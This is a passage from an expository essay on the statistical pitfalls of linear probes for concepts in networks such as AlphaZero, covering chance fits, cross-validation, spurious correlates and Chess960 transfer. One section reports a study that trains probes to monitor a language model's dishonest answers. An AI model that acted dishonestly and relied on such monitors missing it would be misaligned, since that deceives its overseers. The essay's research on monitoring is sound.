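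In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) adopt a pragmatic view that they say many neuroscientists hold. Activity counts as a representation if people can reliably decode the expected content from it and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. This seems the better standard for discovery too. AlphaZero's training rewards accurate evaluations and good moves, so information that affects neither is probably a by-product, and calling it "discovered" would give the agent too much credit. If nobody has tested whether the agent uses a concept, it is safer to say that the concept became decodable through training.

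### The definitions applied to three cases

Suppose we encrypt the grids that describe a chess position, so that every position becomes a different string of random-looking digits. No information is lost, because anyone with the key can recover the position and compute every concept from it. Yet a linear probe trained on the encrypted board would score about zero on new positions. If discovery only required information to be present, the encrypted board would count as having discovered every one of those concepts. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) reaches a similar result for language models, whose internal encoding of a sentence contains as much information about a property such as part of speech as the sentence itself. So we should credit training with discovering a concept only if it makes the information about that concept easier to use.

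How easy the information is to use depends on the reader. Suppose we shuffle the board's 64 squares into a fixed new order instead of encrypting it. A person could no longer make sense of the position, and AlphaZero's early layers, which combine neighbouring squares, would be much less suited to it. A linear probe trained on the shuffled board would do exactly as well as before, because it can move each weight to its square's new position. A high probe score shows that a concept is easy to extract with a weighted sum, but extracting it might be hard for a different reader.

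Lampinen and colleagues also consider homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. An agent that worked this way could use the material balance in every decision, even though no simple probe could find it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an agent, but because one is possible, a failed probe can't rule out that an agent has discovered the concept.

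Two agents can have equal probe scores but compute different things. Suppose each has a layer with two activations, x₁ for material balance and x₂ for mobility, and both produce the same activations for every position. Any probe on this layer scores the same for both agents. But agent A computes its value output as tanh(x₁), and agent B as tanh(x₂). When the side to move has extra material but little mobility, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, A's evaluation is 0.76 and B's is −0.76. Setting x₁ to zero changes A's evaluation to 0 and has no effect on B's. If discovery requires use, only A can have discovered material balance.

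Real networks show a milder version of this. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network trained to classify inputs by two features, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. It classified new inputs perfectly by both, yet the easy feature explained over half of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard feature only about 5%. The network's activations looked very similar to those of networks trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from those of networks trained on the hard feature alone.

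Check is a different case because the rules force any competent player to take account of it. AlphaZero's policy output learns to match a search that considers only legal moves, and it could hardly do this well without some information about check. If the agent acquired this information through training and uses it, check meets the definition of discovery. But people wrote check into the rules, so finding it in the agent gives little evidence about whether the agent and human players share any insight. A concept such as king safety is more informative, because a player can neglect it and still make only legal moves. The rules also don't determine how an agent encodes check, as the weak probe scores for Hammersborg and Strümke's 4 by 5 agent suggest.

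### The convergence argument

If an agent that never saw human data ends up with human concepts, perhaps the concepts belong to the game. The argument is that neither AlphaZero nor human players can examine every continuation, so both need features that predict the result without playing the game out. The rules of chess determine which features predict well. People worked out their theory before AlphaZero existed, and AlphaZero learned without their games, so neither copied the other. If both came to rely on the same features, the most natural explanation is the game, the main thing they have in common.

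The results from AlphaZero fit this argument well. Separate training runs produced very similar concept scores, many of the scores rose as the agent's play improved, and the piece values fitted to its evaluations were close to those in chess books.

Freiesleben discusses a general version of the argument that is popular in machine learning: networks now perform tasks for which people rely on concepts, so they must have developed the same concepts. He connects it with natural kinds, which are categories, such as the chemical elements, that exist independently of human goals. The philosopher W. V. Quine believed that people have an innate ability to find such kinds. If networks arrive at the same concepts as people, this would suggest that people also form them to solve complex prediction problems.

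But Freiesleben doubts that a shared task leads to shared concepts, because there is usually more than one way to do it. For example, a network may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use. In chess, AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 both play far better than people, yet they seem to value material differently, so strong play doesn't require one particular set of concepts.

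A bigger problem is that a layer of AlphaZero describes each position with thousands of numbers. A probe can decode any function close to a weighted sum of them, even on new positions, whether or not a player needs that function. Human concepts may be among these functions, along with many others that nobody has named. If so, a probe could find them even if the agent and people shared no insight.

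How much this weakens the argument depends on how often probes succeed when the agent does not share the concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that probes succeed for 90% of the concepts an agent shares with people and 80% of those it doesn't. A success then multiplies the odds that the agent shares the concept by 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. If probes succeed for only 10% of the concepts it doesn't share, a success multiplies the odds by 9. Foil concepts are one way to estimate how often probes succeed for concepts the agent doesn't share.

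This objection mostly doesn't apply to AlphaZero's piece values, because McGrath and colleagues fitted them to the network's evaluations rather than its activations. The convergence argument is therefore more convincing for material than for concepts supported only by a successful probe.

### Agents built on human data

The convergence argument works only for an agent that couldn't have learned the concepts from people. This excludes agents that start as language models, which developers train on large amounts of human text before applying reinforcement learning. Suppose such an agent practises chess by self-play, and a probe then decodes "fork" from its activations. Its training text probably included explanations of forks and annotated games. The agent may have learned the concept from that text, so its agreement with human players is no longer evidence that the concept comes from the game.

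Probing the model before and after reinforcement learning would only partly solve this. A higher score afterwards would show that the later training made forks easier to decode, but perhaps only by strengthening a distinction the model had already learned from text. Harding also notes that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, so it is unclear which stage gave a representation its function. This question doesn't arise for AlphaZero, which had a single training objective. Its rules and input format also don't mention forks.

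The score doesn't show whether an agent learned a concept independently. Tomlin and colleagues' imitation network and the self-play agent ELF OpenGo had very similar scores across Go terms, although only the imitation network had learned by copying moves. To establish whether an agent learned a concept independently, we have to know what it trained on. An agent built on human text could still discover an idea that no text contains, but researchers would then have no existing human concept to use in labeling the positions.

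## Small labelled sets: chance fits and unstable directions

To claim discovery, researchers need a probe score that is too high to be due to chance. McGrath and colleagues were fairly safe from chance fits because a computer could label as many positions as they wanted. Labelled sets are much smaller when people have to find the positions by hand. Researchers who probed a network on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, had 40 positions per concept. A linear probe has a weight for each activation in a layer, often a thousand or more, so it can have far more weights than there are labelled positions.

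### How many labellings a plane can separate

A linear probe for a yes/no concept divides activation space with a flat boundary. With two activations the boundary is a line, with three it is a plane, and "plane" will do for the higher-dimensional versions too. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that such a boundary can separate. For n points with d activations each, the number is

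2 × [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d) ]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n−1, and is zero if k is larger than n−1. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which means that they don't line up more than they have to. With two activations, for example, no three points may lie on one line.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If a plane separates the existing points according to some labelling, the new point falls on one side of that plane, so the labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a separating plane can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift of the plane then puts the point on either side. Requiring the plane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that extend in both ways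 equals the number of separable labellings of the existing points in one dimension fewer. Repeating this step produces the sum.

If n is at most d + 1, the sum includes every possible term and equals 2ⁿ, the total number of labellings, so a plane can separate any labelling. The same result follows from algebra, because fitting the probe exactly means solving n equations, one per position, with d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the constant b). In general position, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. The labels can also be values of a concept that varies over a range, in which case the probe would reach a training r² of 1.

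The earlier bishop-pair example had four training states and two activations, so n was one more than d + 1. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The two exceptions put states A and D on one side and B and C on the other. A perfect fit to those four states was very weak evidence, because a line would probably have separated random labels too.

With realistic numbers, the fit means even less. Suppose researchers have 40 positions with a concept and 40 without it, and probe a layer with 1,024 activations. Since 80 is far below 1,025, a plane can separate the positions under any of the 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) possible labellings. The researchers could assign the labels by coin toss and still find a probe that gets all 80 right, so a perfect training fit would give them no information about the concept.

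Cover also showed that a random labelling has an even chance of being separable when there are two points for each adjustable weight, which means 2,050 positions in this example and 32,770 for a layer of AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues' training sets for yes/no concepts were all far enough above 32,770 to make a perfect chance fit practically impossible. Partial chance fits would still occur. For example, if we fitted 16,384 weights to 100,000 random numbers without a penalty, we should expect a training r² of about 0.16.

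Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. The share of labellings that a plane can separate then depends on the number of dimensions the points span, not the number of activations. If the 80 positions, with the constant counted in, spanned only 30 dimensions and were in general position within them, a plane could separate about 1% of the labellings, so a perfect fit would be informative. Researchers can check this by computing the rank of the table of activations, with a column of ones added for the constant; if the rank is 80, a plane can fit any labelling.

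Cover called a new point ambiguous if one plane that separates the training points puts it on the "yes" side and another puts it on the "no" side. When n is no larger than d, every new point in general position is ambiguous. The 80 labels alone can't determine the answer for any unlabelled position, so the probe's answer also depends on the regularisation term and the fitting method. Cover's calculation deliberately ignores the possibility that points of the same category bunch together. A probe trained on few labels has to rely on such bunching to predict anything.

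### What a held-out score can and can't show

Testing on new positions exposes a chance fit. A probe trained on 80 coin tosses should get about 50% of new positions right, however well it fitted the old ones. The test score is still subject to luck, though. If a probe is guessing, its accuracy on m balanced test positions has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / m)

With 80 test positions, the standard deviation of a guessing probe's accuracy is 5.6 percentage points, or 0.11 on McGrath and colleagues' rescaled accuracy. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study that decodes speech from EEG recordings of the brain, gives 58.75% as the 5% significance threshold for 80 observations in two classes. Exceeding this threshold takes at least 48 correct answers, which a guessing probe gets slightly less than once in twenty tries.

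Researchers usually run more than one probe. If they probe 20 layers and report the best result, they have 20 chances to get a high accuracy by luck. When the probes are only guessing and the layers are independent, at least one layer exceeds 58.75% about 60% of the time, and the best layer's accuracy averages about 60%. A chart of the results would appear to show the concept emerging at some layer, even though the network does not represent it. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, the researchers would have to raise the threshold for each layer to about two-thirds correct.

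| Test positions | Standard error | Average best of 20 guessing probes | Average best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.6 points | 60% | 65% |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 53% | 55% |
| 30,000 | 0.3 points | 50.5% | 50.8% |

The last column could represent 20 layers at 10 checkpoints. Both columns somewhat overstate the problem, because neighbouring layers of AlphaZero are correlated and probes on them will tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 probes gave identical answers, the best would average 50% like the rest. The true inflation lies between these extremes and can only be found by measuring it.

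If researchers have only 80 labelled positions, setting some aside for testing leaves even fewer for training. Cross-validation is the usual compromise. The researchers divide the positions into, say, five groups of 16, train on four groups and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each group once. This uses scarce labels well, but the five scores share most of their training data, so their spread is a poor guide to the error in their average. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found error bars of about ±10% for 100 samples in experiments related to brain imaging, and reported that the standard error across the groups strongly underestimates them. Cross-validation therefore doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, since two ordinary standard errors for 100 samples also come to 10 points.

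*Validating the Validation* (2019), a paper on predicting the biological activity of chemicals, repeated Varoquaux's simulations with AUC in place of accuracy. The error bars were again often too narrow, even for artificial data with well-behaved distributions and groups of equal size. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* reports that Combrisson and Jerbi obtained accuracies as high as 70% by chance on small two-class data sets with uninformative labels.

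### Remedies for chance and selection

Nested cross-validation tests a probe on data that played no part in choosing it. In the example, the researchers set aside one group of 16 positions and use cross-validation on the other 64 to compare all 20 layers and all settings of λ. They retrain the best combination on the 64 positions and test it once on the 16, then repeat the process with each of the other groups set aside. Picking the best of 20 layers therefore no longer inflates the score. Because each round may select a different layer, the score describes the whole procedure rather than one particular layer. If the rounds disagree, the researchers have little reason to say that the concept "appears at layer 12". Nested cross-validation does not remove the ordinary sampling error that comes from having only 80 positions.

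A permutation test estimates how well the procedure does by chance. The researchers shuffle the labels among the positions, which breaks any connection with the activations, and run everything again. They do this many times and compute

p = (number of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real one + 1) / (number of shuffled runs + 1)

*Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* used 100 shuffles and repeated a full six-fold cross-validation for each. The smallest p-value this allows is 1/101, or about 0.01. Each shuffled run must repeat the whole analysis. If the real result is the best of 20 layers, each shuffled run must also report its best of 20; otherwise the test ignores the advantage of picking the best layer. This procedure accounts for the correlation between layers, because the shuffled runs use the same layers.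 It is also safer than a formula when there are very few labels. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* recommends at least 100 samples before relying on binomial thresholds like the 58.75% above.

A small p-value rules out only the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations. Probes on the raw board or on an untrained network could pass the same test.

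The simplest remedy is a fresh test set. Researchers choose the layer and λ using the positions they already have, record the choice, and then label new positions for a single test. This takes almost no work when a program supplies the labels, and Hammersborg and Strümke could generate half a million positions per concept. When a grandmaster has to supply them, a fresh set of 80 may take as much work as the original study, but it would still be more useful than probing another 20 layers with the old set.

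### Positions from the same game

All the calculations so far treat positions as independent, but positions from the same game are not. Consecutive positions differ by a single move, the pawn structure may last for 20 moves, and a player who has the bishop pair on move 15 often still has it on move 25. If researchers pool the positions and split them at random, near-copies of the training positions end up in the test set.

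Suppose the 80 positions come from four games, 20 from each. In two of the games the side to move has the bishop pair in every chosen position, and in the other two it never does. A probe could score almost perfectly by recognising the four games from their pawn structures. A random split wouldn't reveal this, because positions from every game would appear in both the training and test sets. If whole games were held out, the pawn structures in the test set would be new to the probe, and its score would fall towards chance if it had learned nothing else. The data should therefore be split by game, with all the positions from a game in the same set. For agents in other environments, the unit is the episode, or the level if the agent plays the same level several times.

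Splitting by game makes the test fair but doesn't restore the lost sample size. A standard approximation for m positions from each game, where r is the correlation between the probe's successes within a game, is

effective number of positions = total number / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Eighty test positions from eight games, with r = 0.5, carry about as much information as 15 independent ones, so the standard error rises from 5.6 points to about 13. The EEG study of disorders of consciousness notes that temporal correlations can also shift the actual chance level away from 50%. In a permutation test, researchers should therefore exchange labels between whole games, because shuffling single positions would destroy the correlation within games.

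Removing duplicates, as McGrath and colleagues did, leaves near-duplicates in place. Their risk was probably small, because they drew on so many games that a sample spread evenly across them would contain fewer than two positions from each. The risk is greater for a hand-picked set, which may include several instructive positions from one famous game. In self-play, separate games may also be near-copies if the agent strongly favours certain moves and repeats nearly the same opening, so it makes sense to group those games by opening before splitting the data.

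### How much the concept direction moves

A good held-out score supports the claim that a concept is decodable. Researchers often also use the concept direction itself to compare layers or to alter the agent's activations, and this direction can be much less certain than the score.

Wenkmann and Garreau studied one source of this uncertainty in image classifiers, language models and other networks. Kim and colleagues' method contrasts examples of a concept with random ones, and each random draw produces a slightly different direction. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this variability by summing the variance of each weight over repeated draws. They proved that with a fixed set of concept examples and N random reference examples, the total falls in proportion to 1/N as N becomes large, so ten times as many reference examples should reduce it to a tenth. The proof covers sigmoid probes with a penalty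 on squared weights and needs some mild assumptions, for instance that the reference examples surround the average concept example.

Their experiments, with N between 10 and 300, mostly agree with a rate of roughly 1/N, but the rate depends on how one computes the direction. They fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where any b above zero is variability that more reference examples don't remove over that range. For one layer of an image classifier, the fitted variance falls by a factor of about 21 between N = 10 and N = 300 if the direction is the difference between the two averages, compared with 30 under an exact 1/N law. It falls by a factor of about 7 for the sigmoid probe and only 1.6 for the hinge-loss classifier, the default in the original software. In this layer, "roughly 1/N" is therefore fair for the difference of averages but overstates how fast the variance falls for the hinge-loss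 classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of averages when the aim is a stable direction.

A score derived from the direction can stay unstable even when the direction itself has stabilised. Kim and colleagues' sensitivity score for a class, such as "zebra", is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along the concept direction would raise the network's output for that class. Since the score counts only signs, pictures for which the step makes almost no difference can change sign with a very slight change in the direction. Suppose 60 of 100 pictures have clearly positive sensitivity and 40 are close to zero. The score can then be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The 40 pictures may also change sign together, because they all depend on the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most settings the variance of the score levelled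 off while the variance of the direction kept falling. They recommend averaging the score over several independent draws of moderate size, which reduces its variance in proportion to the number of draws.

In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau held the reference procedure fixed and varied the number of concept examples. This is the more relevant test for hand-labelled chess positions, because any archive can supply random positions but examples of the concept are scarce. More concept examples generally made the direction and size of the sensitivities more stable for images, tables, text and image-text combinations, though the sign-based score again behaved less predictably. They warn against confusing stability with quality, since a larger set of examples can still represent the intended concept badly. Similarly, their main theorem shows that with unlimited reference examples the direction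 settles on a value that depends on the particular concept examples, so a different set of 40 positions would give a different direction, and both directions would look perfectly stable.

### Probes trained on a handful of examples

Small labelled sets can still produce useful probes. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on language models with between one and ten positive examples and many negative ones. They were interested in monitoring, where a developer may have thousands of records of a model behaving well but only a few of it misbehaving. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 negative examples. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 340 negative examples. They tested every probe on held-out sets with equal numbers of positive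 and negative examples, and repeated the training with ten random arrangements of the data.

The extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, compared with training on as few negatives as positives. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost vanished (0.000 and 0.007). Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write additional spam. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but the results got worse with ten or twenty times as many, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

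This doesn't conflict with Cover's result. Gemma-2-9b has 3,584 activations per token at the layer Tyagi and Heimersheim probed, so a plane could probably have separated almost any labelling of 1,760 emails. Cover's result rules out drawing conclusions from the training fit, but they rely on held-out tests. Their probes could work because spam and ordinary email form well-separated groups in the activations, and Cover's calculation left out this kind of grouping.

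Their tasks were favourable in several ways. They acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and they kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. Earlier research had identified a good layer for spam probes in Gemma. They fixed the probe settings for their main results in advance, which avoids one kind of selection, but the averages above cover the five types of probe with the highest AUC. The benefit of extra negatives for email didn't clearly extend to text-message spam, where the AUC rose by 0.012 but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 3 points. A few positives would be much less reassuring for an agent trained by self-play, where nobody knows in advance whether the concept is there.

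### Why good predictions don't identify a concept

Even a probe that predicts very well may have a direction that is mostly noise. Suppose again that a layer has 1,024 activations. Each varies independently, with a standard deviation of 1, among positions with the concept and among positions without it. The averages of the two groups lie a distance D apart. We estimate the concept direction as the difference between the averages of k positive examples and a practically unlimited number of negative ones. The noise in this estimate has a squared length of about 1,024/k. For two probes trained on separate sets of k positives, the cosine of the angle between their directions is about

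D² / (D² + 1,024/k)

| Distance D | Positives k | AUC on new positions | Angle between two probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | above 0.99 | 60° |
| 4 | 10 | 0.85 | 82° |
| 10 | 1,000 | above 0.99 | 8° |
| 4 | 1,000 | above 0.99 | 20° |

In the first row, both probes rank new positions almost without error, although their directions are 60 degrees apart and about half of each direction's squared length is noise. In the second row, the probes are still useful, with an AUC of 0.85, but their directions are nearly perpendicular. The noise hardly hurts the predictions because it is spread over a thousand activations and mostly averages out for any given position. But the noise matters a great deal when researchers treat the direction as the agent's own representation of the concept. If they push the activations along it to see whether the agent's move changes, much of the push goes into directions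 unrelated to the concept.

Researchers can check for this problem by training two probes on separate halves of the positive examples, keeping positions from the same game in the same half, and measuring the angle between the two directions. A large angle means that the labelled set is too small to locate the concept, however well the probes score. A small angle shows that the direction is stable, but it may not represent the intended concept. For example, if every unsafe king in the labelled set came from a position with the queens still on the board, both probes could learn a direction for the presence of queens.

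## Probes that detect a correlate of the concept

A probe meant to detect unsafe kings is spurious if it has instead learned to detect whether the queens are on the board. It scores well because the queens' presence usually accompanies an unsafe king, and it will keep scoring well on new positions as long as the two occur together. McGrath and colleagues point out that testing on held-out positions can show that a correlate carries over to new positions, but not whether the network computes the concept itself. The network may represent both the concept and the correlate, while the probe detects only the correlate. It may also represent only the correlate, in which case the agent hasn't learned the concept the probe is named after.

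Here is an example with invented numbers. A knight has an outpost when it stands deep in enemy territory, protected by a pawn, on a square where no enemy pawn can chase it away. The centre is closed when the pawns in the middle of the board block one another. Suppose that a balanced set has 10,000 positions, and that the centre is closed in 90% of those with an outpost and in 20% of those without:

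| | Closed centre | Open centre |
|---|---|---|
| Outpost | 4,500 | 500 |
| No outpost | 1,000 | 4,000 |

A probe that uses only the centre, and predicts "outpost" whenever it is closed, classifies 4,500 + 4,000 positions correctly, or 85%. If we match the two groups so that a share q of each has a closed centre, the probe is correct on a share q of the outposts and a share 1 − q of the other positions, which averages to 50% whatever q is.

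Testing on more positions from the same source doesn't show that the probe is detecting a correlate. Increasing the test set from 80 positions to 8,000 reduces the sampling error from about 4 points to 0.4, but the score still settles at 85%. A larger training set helps if the layer also carries information about outposts, because the 1,500 positions that break the pattern then shift the probe's weights towards that information. A training set of 100 would contain only about 15 such positions, which a probe with a thousand weights could fit by chance. If the layer carries no information about outposts beyond what can be inferred from the centre, the score stays at 85%.

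### Probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe performs when its training pictures never contain the concept. They used an image classifier, ResNet50, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each object, they trained a standard probe on 50 pictures that contained it and 50 that didn't. They then ran the probe on more pictures without the object until it had wrongly accepted 50. They trained a second probe with these false positives in place of the real examples, so the second "horse" probe was trained on pictures that the first had mistaken for horses. They tested both probes on the same 200 pictures.

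The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately wrong ones 74%. Guessing gives 50%, so the wrong probes kept about three-quarters of the standard probes' advantage over guessing. The standard and wrong probes for the same object also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the standard "sink" and "toilet" probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is an unreliable measure of whether a probe represents its concept, and that the standard probes rely heavily on correlates.

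The accuracy result is convincing, but the cosine is harder to interpret. The first probe was used to choose the second probe's examples, so the two were bound to be somewhat similar. Two standard probes trained on different sets of 50 pictures might not be much more similar, because directions from small samples are noisy. The wrong probes may also have learned more than background. The false positives for "dog" included pictures of other animals, and being an animal is part of being a dog, so a probe that detects animals is still wrong but closer to the concept than one that detects grass.

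To measure the problem more directly, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random scenes and called the resulting score "hard accuracy". A probe that depends on pasture to recognise horses should fail when the horse stands somewhere else. Because a linear probe's output is a sum, they could also calculate how much each region of the picture contributed to it. Their segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that fall inside the object's outline.

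They compared several ways to find a direction. The standard probe is a logistic regression, and a simpler one takes the difference between the average activations. A third kind learns to predict the object's outline, and a mixed probe averages this direction with the standard one. They also trained a pooled version of each, which gives a feature the same weight wherever it occurs in the picture. These are averages over five repetitions, so the standard probe's accuracy differs slightly from the 81% above:

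| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Standard, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Outline, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

Pooling improved both measures for the standard probe without any loss of ordinary accuracy. The outline probes had the best hard accuracy, but selecting probes by ordinary accuracy would have ruled them out. Their high segmentation scores are less impressive because these probes were trained to predict the outline. No probe did well on the new backgrounds. Some of the drop may come from ResNet50 itself, which was trained on ordinary photographs and may process a horse pasted into a random scene differently.

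Their remaining measure, augmentation robustness, records how much a probe's output moves when a picture changes in a way that leaves the concept alone, for example when it is flipped or turned grey. If v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and Δx is the change in the activations, then

R = 1 − average of |v · Δx| / |Δx|

All the probes scored above 0.9, but this is weak evidence. In a space with so many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so a direction picked at random would also score close to 1.

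Increasing the training data from 10 to 250 examples of each kind improved the standard probes on both ordinary and hard accuracy, but hardly changed the results for the difference of averages. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one exception barely moves an average, but it can move the boundary of a logistic regression. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of averages because its direction is stable, but here it had the lowest hard accuracy in the table. It seems to settle on a direction that includes the correlates after only a few examples.

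Even so, the typical probe seems to respond partly to its concept as well as to a correlate. A small step along the "dog" direction raised the network's output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most unrelated classes.

### Why a probe uses more than it needs

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe often uses the correlate even when the layer represents the concept perfectly and the correlate adds no accuracy. Their result concerns max-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same boundary if trained long enough.

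Suppose that x₁ represents the outpost and x₂ the closed centre, and take four invented training positions:

| Position | Outpost | x₁ | x₂ | Distance from boundary using x₁ alone | Distance using x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | yes | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| C | no | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| D | no | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The sign of x₁ gives the right answer for all four positions. The sign of x₂ is right only for A and C, but these are the two positions closest to the boundary. Giving x₂ some weight moves the boundary away from them, and weighting x₁ and x₂ equally gives the largest possible margin. The probe still gets all four right. But for a new position with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, an outpost with a very open centre, the sum is −1 and the probe outputs "no outpost".

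By Kumar and colleagues' lemma, a max-margin probe will give a correlate some weight if the correlate separates the examples closest to the clean probe's boundary, even if it isn't useful for the labelled set as a whole. The proof assumes that concept and correlate occupy separate activations, which should make a clean probe easier to find. The lemma doesn't directly cover McGrath and colleagues' probes, which minimise squared error with a penalty on the weights.

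Kumar and colleagues also propose a way to measure the damage, using the examples where the usual correlation fails. In the outpost example these are the 500 outposts with an open centre and the 1,000 closed centres without an outpost. The spuriousness score compares a probe's accuracy on these examples with that of a clean probe, trained on data in which the correlate never varies:

spuriousness = | 1 − (probe's accuracy) / (clean probe's accuracy) |

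The closed-centre probe gets all 1,500 wrong, so it scores 1, and a probe that matches the clean one scores 0. To compute this score, researchers need labels for the correlate as well as the concept, so they have to suspect the right correlate first.

Kumar and colleagues ran their experiments on language models, where one task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words such as "no" and "never", so a probe for these negation words can succeed by detecting contradiction. When they trained a network to hide negation from a probe, the probe's accuracy stayed above 50%, at a level that depended on how strongly negation and contradiction were correlated in the data. They point out that even perfect removal would leave the probe at that level, because the features for contradiction would still predict negation. Their results also cast doubt on experiments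 that remove a probe's direction to test whether a network uses the concept, since removing the direction also removes correlated features.

### Chess from shuffled starting positions

Chess960 shuffles the back rank, which disrupts the piece arrangements that familiar openings produce. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether probes trained on standard chess still work without those arrangements.

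The probed network learned chess by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained it on positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and the network learned to predict about 15 billion of these estimates. It plays at grandmaster level in fast online games without search. Because its training positions came from human games, probing this network can test the method but can't show what an agent discovers through self-play.

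For standard chess, Lomasov and colleagues took labelled positions from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 that experts had sorted by theme. For Chess960, strong players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The best of their three kinds of probe was a sparse linear one, with these accuracies:

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
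|---|---|---|---|
| Advance of a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advance of f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Switching to Chess960 lowered accuracy for every concept and every kind of probe, by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Lomasov and colleagues report a 10–20% drop in their abstract, but only 4 of the 18 drops are larger than 10 points.

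They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts. As evidence, they report that it plays far worse at Chess960, closer to amateur level. Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain the network's play, because virtually every new game soon reaches positions not in the training data. The two claims are compatible if "memorised patterns" means common arrangements of pieces rather than whole boards. A network could recognise such arrangements in positions it has never seen and still play badly at Chess960, where the pieces start on different squares.

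But the probe, rather than the network's representation, may fail to transfer. In standard chess, an outpost tends to come with a typical arrangement of the other pieces, and a probe can learn to detect that arrangement. The probe could then do badly on Chess960 even if the network represents outposts equally well in both games. If so, a new probe trained on Chess960 should recover the lost accuracy. The results conflict. New probes did worse than transferred ones on all six concepts with logistic regression and better on all six with a small neural network, while new sparse probes did better on three and worse on three. With 40 examples per concept and five-fold cross-validation, each new probe trained on only about 32 examples, so a low score may reflect the shortage of data.

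The small sample also makes the size of each drop in accuracy uncertain. If each test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, the standard error would be about 5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all six concepts, but the choice of positions may explain some of it. Different people chose and labelled the two sets, and if the Chess960 examples were less clear-cut, accuracy would drop for any network. Training the same probes on the board positions instead of the network's activations would show how much of the drop occurs without the network.

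The move being evaluated is another possible correlate. It is part of the network's input, and Lomasov and colleagues recorded activations for the network's own chosen move. A probe for "advance of f, g or h pawns" could therefore do well by detecting that the chosen move pushes one of those pawns. This might also help to explain why accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15, a decline they attribute to the network's drift away from human concepts. The study gives good evidence that probes fitted to standard chess transfer only partly to Chess960, but it doesn't show that memorisation is the reason.

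### Breaking the correlation on purpose

Researchers can also build labelled sets in which the correlate no longer predicts the concept. In a matched pair, the two positions are alike except for the concept. For an outpost, one could take a real position and move one enemy pawn to a square from which it can chase the knight away. The centre, the material and the kings stay the same, so a probe that detects only those gives the same output for both positions. Matched pairs work even for correlates that nobody has thought of, as long as the edit doesn't change them. They can't rule out features that do change with the edit, such as the enemy's pawn structure, and an edited position may be one that no game would reach.

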